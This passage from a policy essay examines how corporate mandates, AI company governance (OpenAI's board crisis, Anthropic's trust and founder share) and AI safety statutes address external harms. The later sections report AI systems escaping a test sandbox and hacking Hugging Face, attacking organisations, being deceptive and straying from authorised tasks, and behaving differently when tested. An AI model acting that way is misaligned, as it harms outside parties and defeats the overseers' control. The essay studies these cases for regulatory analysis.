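One reason may be that spending 2.7% used to seem unusually generous, whereas the law made 2% look like the proper amount. Companies do not always stop at what the law requires, however. The American paper mills discharged on average only about 35% of what their permits allowed. Mills need a margin of safety because they cannot control their discharges exactly, whereas a company can spend exactly 2%.

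The mandate also leaves most external harm unaddressed, because it sets how much a company must spend but not which harms the money must reduce. Its rules exclude money that a company would have spent in the normal course of business, so an incinerator for a chemical plant's own emissions might not count, while the company could meet its target by building a school beside the plant.

*Beyond disclosure* gives some evidence that the law did more than redirect company money. It compared 238 companies from India and 31 other countries between 2010 and 2018, and found that Indian companies' environmental and social ratings rose relative to those of similar companies abroad. Companies that raised their spending substantially and had independent, expert committees accounted for the improvement, which was much smaller at companies that gave the money to political causes or opaque family trusts.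 Ratings are a weak measure of harm, and good companies may have chosen to comply well. Still, no one has shown as good a result for section 166, which is hard to test because it covered every Indian company at once and names no quantity to measure.

Parliament can also easily shrink a precise mandate. A bill introduced in March 2026 would double the profit threshold to 100 million rupees and exempt some classes of company, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026). The European Union's Omnibus similarly cut back its directive.

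### Harms that nobody counts

All these studies rely on harms that are frequent and recorded. Californian workers file injury claims, paper mills report their waste every month, and factories report their releases of listed chemicals to a federal inventory. That inventory has covered PFOA only since 2020, so it would have missed DuPont's emissions in the 1980s.

A rule's effect on rare disasters is as hard to detect as a fall in the number of shareholder suits, because there are so few events to count. If each of 409 companies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe every year, a rule that halved the risk would prevent only about two catastrophes across the whole group in a decade. Bank failures and the worst accidents that AI developers fear are more like these rare catastrophes than like broken fingers in a workshop.

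This selection biases any comparison with directors' duties in favour of statutes. Legislators write specific rules for harms they already understand, and researchers then study the rules that produce good data. Supporters of open-ended duties make their strongest claims about harms nobody has yet identified, and no study here tests those claims. Opponents can reply that the statistical studies of directors' discretion and shareholder suits covered ordinary pollution and taxes, and found few reliable results.

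Researchers could learn more about rare disasters by counting the smaller failures that come before them, such as a bank's breaches of its own risk limits or a chemical plant's minor leaks. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, so researchers usually depend on rules that require companies to report them.

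## AI companies whose boards were given a public mission

There are no inspection records or emissions inventories for the harms that AI developers fear most, so evidence on how their boards behave comes from a few case studies. The two best known are OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both gave power over the company to people charged with ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, which is about as broad a mandate as a director could have.

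OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary and sold part of that to investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board kept full control. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in and told them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors seem to have had no obligation except to carry out the mission, and they held few if any shares.

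Investors did not elect these directors, and few of the directors had a personal stake in the share price. Most of the pressures that Bebchuk and Tallarita expect to keep boards loyal to shareholders were therefore missing.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a member. The sixth member, the chair Greg Brockman, left the same day. The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to press reports, some directors thought he was turning research into products too fast, and he had clashed with one of them, Helen Toner, over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

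Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Two days after the dismissal, the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues.

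On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the threat even though he had helped to dismiss Altman as a director. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors used their wide mandate to dismiss Altman, although Bebchuk and Tallarita had predicted that boards would not use such mandates. The directors had the legal power to do so and no shareholder could vote them out, but within five days they agreed to reinstate him.

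### Employees and suppliers who own shares

A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, attributes the OpenAI board's defeat to the company's staff and Microsoft. The title borrows a term from Hart and Zingales, in whose theory scattered shareholders sell out to a polluting bidder. OpenAI instead had what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", people and firms that the company cannot work without and that also own a claim on its future profits.

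Salaried employees usually have reason to prefer a cautious employer, since they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Shares give them reason to accept more risk, and young companies pay in shares because they have little cash. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about $2.8 million at the later one. While Altman was out, some outside investors considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Employees also risked little by quitting, because rivals were desperate for skilled AI developers. Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI relied on its servers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

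The chapter's account of what drove events is openly speculative. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented a dismissal that the board barely explained. Some may have thought the company would do more good with him. Signing a letter is consistent with all of these motives, and nobody has separated them.

If shares were the main cause, the obvious remedy would be to pay people differently. The chapter considers grants that deliver more shares when the company meets safety goals. But somebody has to measure safety, and the grants would give a researcher whose shares vest in three years little reason to worry about a danger that appears in ten. The chapter also considers bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises. Selling them would raise cash to pay staff, but few investors would want to buy them. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is a serious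 threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can override investors. They accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody and aren't rewarded for getting the mission right, they may hurt investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The only other company they know of with guardians whose mission clashed sharply with investors' interests was Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker.

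When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The nine oversaw the company's social mission and its brand, while Unilever ran finance and operations. For twenty years the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, it once stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors objected to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Israeli law did not let the licensee stop selling there while still selling in Israel. The market value of Unilever, Ben & Jerry's parent company, quickly fell by almost $10 billion, at least six American states decided to sell their holdings in it, and several lawsuits followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the permanent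 rights to the business in Israel and the territories, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. The new parent company then imposed term limits that forced out the chair, and the remaining independent directors resigned.

The losses are less clear-cut than this suggests. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, which explains some of the fall in its shares. The directors also won concessions, including a promise from Unilever to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to spend money on Palestinian almonds for at least ten years, although the two sides later went to court over whether Unilever had kept it. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

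The case is more useful as a warning about vague mandates. The company's founding documents described a "nonpartisan" mission centred on causes such as sustainable farming and charity. Twenty years later, a board that chose its own members read that mission as a reason to take a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A duty to benefit humanity gives directors far more room for this kind of reinterpretation than a duty to buy sustainable milk.

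Fried and Reiter see a risk to both investors and safety at OpenAI too. The directors nearly wiped out the investors by dismissing Altman, who then returned. Researchers known for caution, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. Their departures may have made OpenAI less safe, though they might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety.

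Foundations control some large companies without such upheaval. The chocolate maker Hershey answers to a trust that funds a school, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk to a foundation that supports medical research. But these bodies need their companies' profits to do their work, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit may have to stop the company from doing something lucrative, and Hershey's record is little evidence of how that would go.

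Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who left, instead argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that governments should regulate AI companies because self-governance does not reliably withstand the pressure for profit. Roberto Tallarita, Bebchuk's co-author, had written soon after the dismissal that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash.

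These interpretations suggest different reforms. The Harvard chapter would start by changing how companies pay people, Fried and Reiter would let investors dismiss those charged with protecting the mission, and Toner and McCauley favor legislation. Which reform looks best depends partly on whether the directors were right about Altman. If they were, giving investors more power would have made things worse. The public has not seen enough of the directors' evidence to judge.

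### What the attorneys general made OpenAI keep

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reportedly made new funding conditional on the business becoming a conventional company without a profit cap. But OpenAI could not make the change on its own, because state attorneys general supervise charities, and the nonprofit was chartered in Delaware and operated in California. After talks with both states' attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October both attorneys general said they would not object to the revised plan, subject to conditions.

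The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints every director. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation can replace anyone they remove. The mission also changed slightly, dropping the word "safe". In 2019 it was to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people) that is "safe and benefits all of humanity". It is now to ensure that such AI benefits all of humanity.

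The attorneys general apparently also insisted on an unusual clause in OpenAI's charter. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On other matters, they balance interests as directors of any public benefit corporation do. Schwarcz's proposed duty for bankers lets a large enough private gain outweigh harm to the public, but OpenAI's clause rules out that trade-off on safety and security. The clause specifies whose interests count but not how much safety is enough.

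The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. This creates a small separation between the Foundation and the company, since every director of the company, including Altman, initially sat on the Foundation's board too.

Fried and Reiter think another crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023 is unlikely soon. The directors who took over afterward presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently, and stopping a project at OpenAI achieves less now that several rivals are as capable. Engineers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere. They expect the risk to grow over twenty years, since nobody knows who will be responsible for the mission by then.

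### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single special-class share that pays nothing but elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Its charter lacks OpenAI's clause on safety, so its directors must always balance the mission against profit.

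The trust's original design included what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them. The company's legal advisers called this a failsafe and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but did not disclose the figure. Fried and Reiter expected the switch to discourage trustees from acting recklessly, but also to make them more likely to do too little. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reviewed the charter in early October 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust, so the power had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

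The trust also lacked a majority at that point because one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The directors it had elected held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic then sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and listed on the Nasdaq exchange, where trading began on 19 November 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a second source of control. A company owned by the seven founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Like the trust's share, it has no claim on profits. The first draft of the filing did not include the founders' share, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity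 Docket, No. 7* (2026) points out, and control in that draft rested with the trust.

The founders also seem to have influence over the trust's side of the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, who may cast the deciding vote. The trust cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

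If Anthropic's trustees believed the company was about to release something dangerous and wanted a new chief executive, they would have to act through the board. They have no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their three directors with people who agree with them, but they would still need one more vote, either from a director they cannot remove on their own or from one the founders helped elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust altogether if employees side with them. He adds that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

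Ordinary investors have lost most of whatever power they had. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. If the old failsafe counts votes the same way, no majority could use it without the founders. This protects Anthropic against a hostile bidder for as long as the founders stay. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will move to staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Staggered terms would also slow a takeover.

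Founder control offers less protection against pressure that does not come from votes, such as the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so it could survive a pause of some months, but a long pause could threaten it because the bills would keep arriving.

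The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces their personal incentive to pursue profit and makes them unusual controlling shareholders. But the public still has to rely on the character of seven people who also run the company, and the trust was supposed to be a check on them.

### Who could enforce the mission

If the guardians neglect the mission, somebody else has to be able to hold them to it.

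| Possible enforcer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Can apparently step in if the Foundation neglects its mission | The trust is not a charity, so they have no similar role |
| Shareholders | Need 2% of the shares to sue over the balance while the company is unlisted | Need only $2 million of shares since the listing |
| Injured outsiders | No claim based on the mission | No claim based on the mission |

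Anthropic's listing has made it much cheaper for campaigners to qualify to sue. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so a 2% stake would have cost $22 billion. At that price, campaigners can now qualify with roughly 24,000 shares. Courts would still defer to how the directors balanced competing interests, and a judge might be as suspicious of the campaigners as the English judge was of ClientEarth.

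The trust itself is harder to police. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue the trustees, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious. Shareholders might sue trustees over lost money but are unlikely to sue them for approving a product that is unsafe but profitable.

Attorneys general have no such conflict, and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the best evidence that an outside enforcer can make a difference. Their conditions kept the Foundation in control and put safety ahead of profit in the charter. But they had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure. Watching a company year after year is harder, and Tallarita has warned that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. They would also have to prove that the board had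 neglected a mission that reasonable people interpret differently.

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. He helped found the nonprofit and gave it much of its early money, then left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed the mission by commercialising the technology with Microsoft. He dropped that suit in June and filed a similar one in federal court in August. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026, and in May the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

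Even if Musk had won his suit against OpenAI, it would have been a poor model for protecting the public. He could afford years of litigation, and he owned a competing AI company that stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles. Most people whom an AI system might harm never donated to its developer. Anthropic never raised money as a charity, so it has no donors who could bring a similar suit.

People who want to restrain these companies are mostly using law that would apply equally to a developer without a public mission. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit in which advocacy organisations allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is another example.

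### Why OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI has sometimes chosen caution since 2023. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

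The board's duty is one possible reason. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety issues, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. But Jain cited company standards, which a developer with no public mission could also adopt. The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI's standards may be stricter because of what its charter and the attorneys general require.

Fear of liability would have pushed the same way. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and California sued over the attack seven weeks after the Reuters report. A model that strays outside its authorised tasks exposes its developer to more such suits. Companies without a public mission have the same worry. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

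Commercial motives could also explain the delay. Businesses do not want to pay for software that deceives them, and the delay was short because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A profit-seeking company might well give up a month or so of sales to avoid selling a bad product.

This makes the decision weak evidence that the mission affects what the company does, though it counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. A better test would be whether the committee stopped a model that met the company's own thresholds and that customers wanted. The attorneys general's conditions explicitly preserve the committee's power to do that, but no such case is publicly known.

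Anthropic's record is also mixed. In 2026 it clashed with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models, a dispute that a company interested only in revenue might have avoided. In February of that year it loosened a safety commitment. It had previously paused work on models that it might classify as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is strong, but a chief executive's statement gives the public no right to enforce it.

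### Few companies, private documents and free rivals

Fried and Reiter found three companies with guardians of this kind. In only two of them did investors have no means of dismissing the guardians, and both had a public crisis. That is a bad record, but two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and one of the companies had operated for two decades before its crisis. OpenAI also inherited its guardians from its time as a nonprofit rather than choosing them for a business with investors. Anthropic has had no comparable crisis, but its structure dates only from 2023, and the founders' special share was a few weeks old at the start of December 2026.

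Much of the important material is private. OpenAI has not published the full powers of its safety committee. For years, Anthropic kept the terms of the trust agreement and the investors' rights agreement confidential, along with the size of the majority needed to use the failsafe. Outsiders would probably not know whether the trustees had quietly talked Anthropic out of a dangerous release or had raised no objections at all.

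The greatest limit, which would remain even if every document were public, is that a mission binds only one company, and its rivals can take up whatever it declines. Suppose three developers are each about to release a product that would do $300 million of expected harm to outsiders, and one of them holds back. If the other two pick up 70% of its customers (Evans and colleagues' rough estimate for pollution shifting between states), the total harm falls by only $90 million out of $900 million. If holding back costs the careful developer $200 million in profit, a board that weighs the two sums honestly will go ahead with the release, even though holding back would be worthwhile if all three did it.

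Leading AI companies still have some influence over one another through shared research and the example they set. A company far ahead of the others would have more, but the leaders are now close together. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei therefore asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will not slow down alone.

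## Statutes aimed at AI developers

A statute can bind every AI developer, whereas a public mission binds only the developer that has it. California's law for frontier developers has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own in August 2026. The three American laws require much less than an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

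### From reasonable care to disclosure

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California State Senate, 2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and to take "reasonable care" not to produce one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It also barred them from releasing a model if that risk was unreasonable.

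This duty was about as open-ended as the one British directors owe under section 172, but the company owed it, and the state attorney general could enforce it. The attorney general could seek a court order before anyone was hurt, and could also seek damages. If a violation injured people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. Courts could also disregard subsidiaries that a group had set up to avoid liability, the gap that Akey and Appel found polluters using.

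Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols should be compulsory. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

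Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), still selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the veto message's standard, SB 53 is worse than SB 1047 because it leaves out even more of the smaller developers. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty of care, which suggests that he objected at least partly to what SB 1047 required.

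| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty about the model itself | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Safety plan | Must be good enough to meet the duty of care | Developer decides how strict it is, publishes it and must follow it |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
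| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders and damages | Yes | Not in the Act |

California lost less than the table suggests, because negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place, already requires reasonable care. The bigger loss was a public enforcer who could act on an unreasonable risk before it injured anyone. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that a safety plan be precise enough for a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed it. SB 53's preamble says safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no section of the act requires them to.

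In exchange, California got a law, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. Large developers used to publish safety plans voluntarily and could abandon them at will. Now they break the law if they ignore their own plan or make misleading statements about following it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries, but DuPont's regulators received no comparable reports in 1984.

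### The state laws and the European Act

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

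New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill that would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

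But New York's amended text, published by the State Senate, creates a regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the Act and add reporting requirements. Large developers pay for the office. They must also file a statement naming their major owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, although the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

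The Illinois General Assembly brought back the audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audits make it harder for a company to publish a strict plan and quietly ignore it. But a company with a weak plan can pass, because the auditor checks compliance with the Act, and the Act lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

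Other states may follow Illinois. A New York State Senate bill from May, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026). DLA Piper also describes a proposal for the federal government to license such organisations.

The European Union regulates the model's risks directly. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also "assess and mitigate" those risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Systemic risk covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These providers must also notify the European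 Commission, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Central duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | The same, "in detail" | The same, with yearly audits | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |
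| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; new office | Attorney general; emergency agency | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the state laws gives injured people a new right to sue for a violation. New York and Illinois rule it out expressly, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty.

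### Precise deadlines and vague triggers

The duties to report within 72 hours and to publish a report on a model by the time of its release are rules, because each sets a deadline that is easy to check. The duty to "assess and mitigate" is a standard, because it leaves open how much mitigation is enough.

The duty to follow one's own safety plan falls between a specific rule and an open-ended duty. The state makes the plan binding, but the company writes it and can make it as precise or vague as it likes. A developer that promises to withhold any model scoring above a stated level on a biological weapons test has set itself a specific rule, while one that promises to "take appropriate measures" has promised very little and faces less risk of a fine. New York's requirement for detail may reduce this vagueness a little. The company can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and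 its reasons within 30 days. These laws allow changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to loosen its commitment to pause.

Even the 72-hour rule in the state laws depends on a vague trigger, a "critical safety incident". If nobody has died or been injured and the harm is short of a catastrophe, an incident counts only if a model used deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could dispute the meaning of several of these terms.

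In summer 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations the same summer because a testing partner had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet. California's 15-day rule may not have applied to either company, because exploiting a flaw is not obviously deception and Claude had no barrier to get round. Both companies nevertheless disclosed what had happened.

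SB 1047 defined an incident much more broadly. It would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape within 72 hours. The vetoed bill had the better trigger because it covered near misses, and a regulator needs reports of those to learn anything before a disaster.

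The state laws require a developer that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents and publish basic information about its models. But the penalty clauses in all three apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under them for failing to do so.

### Fines and the decision to release

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer classed as "large" and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum European fine for the larger company is $600 million.

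Suppose that company has a finished model that fails its own safety plan, and waiting a month for better safeguards would cost it a tenth of that month's revenue, or $167 million. Suppose also that the computing power used to train the model cost $1 billion, the amount to which SB 1047's percentages apply. The last column shows how likely the largest fine would have to be for a company that cares only about money to wait.

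| Law | Largest fine | Share of revenue | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | Never enough |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | Never enough |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.5% | Never enough alone |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 1.5% | 56% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 28% |

An attorney general could allege several violations, but changing the first row would take more than 167 of them at $1 million each. SB 1047's fines look weak here too, although the bill also allowed damages and a court order stopping the release. The European fine could change the decision if the company thought enforcement fairly likely. Its €15 million floor matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

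The Commission also has powers that may matter more than fines. It can demand access to a model and order the provider to reduce the model's risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's sale. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, three months off that market would cost it $1 billion, well above the largest fine.

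The state fines can still deter some violations. Even small fines sharply reduced violations at American paper mills, probably because compliance was cheap. Filing a report on time is also cheap, and a company that paid $1 million to avoid filing one would lead people to suspect that the report was damaging. Keeping a valuable model off the market is expensive. SB 53 applies the same $1 million cap to late reports and to releases that break a company's safety plan, but the cap is a plausible deterrent only for late reports.

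A larger fine would not automatically fix this. Raising the fine to 3% of revenue would give companies a much stronger reason to write plans they could not break. Large fines therefore need to be paired with a duty whose content someone other than the company controls, as in the European Act, or with a minimum that every plan must meet.

### Why nobody has written the equivalent of an emission limit

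A legislature that regulated AI as it regulates factories would name the dangerous property of a model and limit it, but legislators have found it hard even to say which models a law covers. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because computing power is easy to measure and a company knows roughly how much it will use. But the threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold by regulation. SB 53 requires officials to recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

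The danger an AI model poses is harder to measure than a pollutant. Two laboratories that test the same water for PFOA should get similar results, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of how much a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Test results depend on how skilfully the testers question the model, which tools they give it, and how much the human participants already knew. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If the law fixed one test in advance, developers could train their models to pass it, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

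The developers also know more than the people who would write the limit. They train the models, run most of the tests and often see a problem months before outsiders do. Government could close part of this gap by hiring, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

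Under Kaplow's cost analysis, another obstacle is that so few companies train frontier models that a technical limit might never justify the cost of writing it.

### Hardening principles, regulating companies and approving releases

The European Act roughly follows the course that Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024, moving from general principles to more specific rules. Article 55 states the aim, and a provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a formal European standard is published. A provider that meets the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that prefers another method has to show the Commission that its method is adequate. Officials can therefore make the law more precise without the legislature reopening it, which gives lobbyists fewer chances to weaken the statute. The drawback is that a provider that follows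 a mistaken standard will have a good defence.

The American states instead enacted precise duties to publish and report, without a general duty to keep models safe. Legislators may eventually learn from the reports what a good safety rule would look like, but agencies cannot develop specific rules from a general duty that the statute does not contain. New York's office can demand more information, but its rulemaking power probably does not extend to setting its own safety limits.

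Another answer is to regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The law would cover companies based on something like their spending on AI research, and regulators would supervise how those companies manage risk across the whole business. Bank supervisors similarly oversee the bank as a whole rather than approve each loan.

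The 2026 attacks strengthen this argument. They happened during testing, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them. Supervision of the whole company would also cover its security, its internal use of unreleased models and the testing partners it hires. The state laws already partly take this approach, since they require plans for internal use and combine a model threshold with a revenue threshold. They also count affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot escape the laws by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

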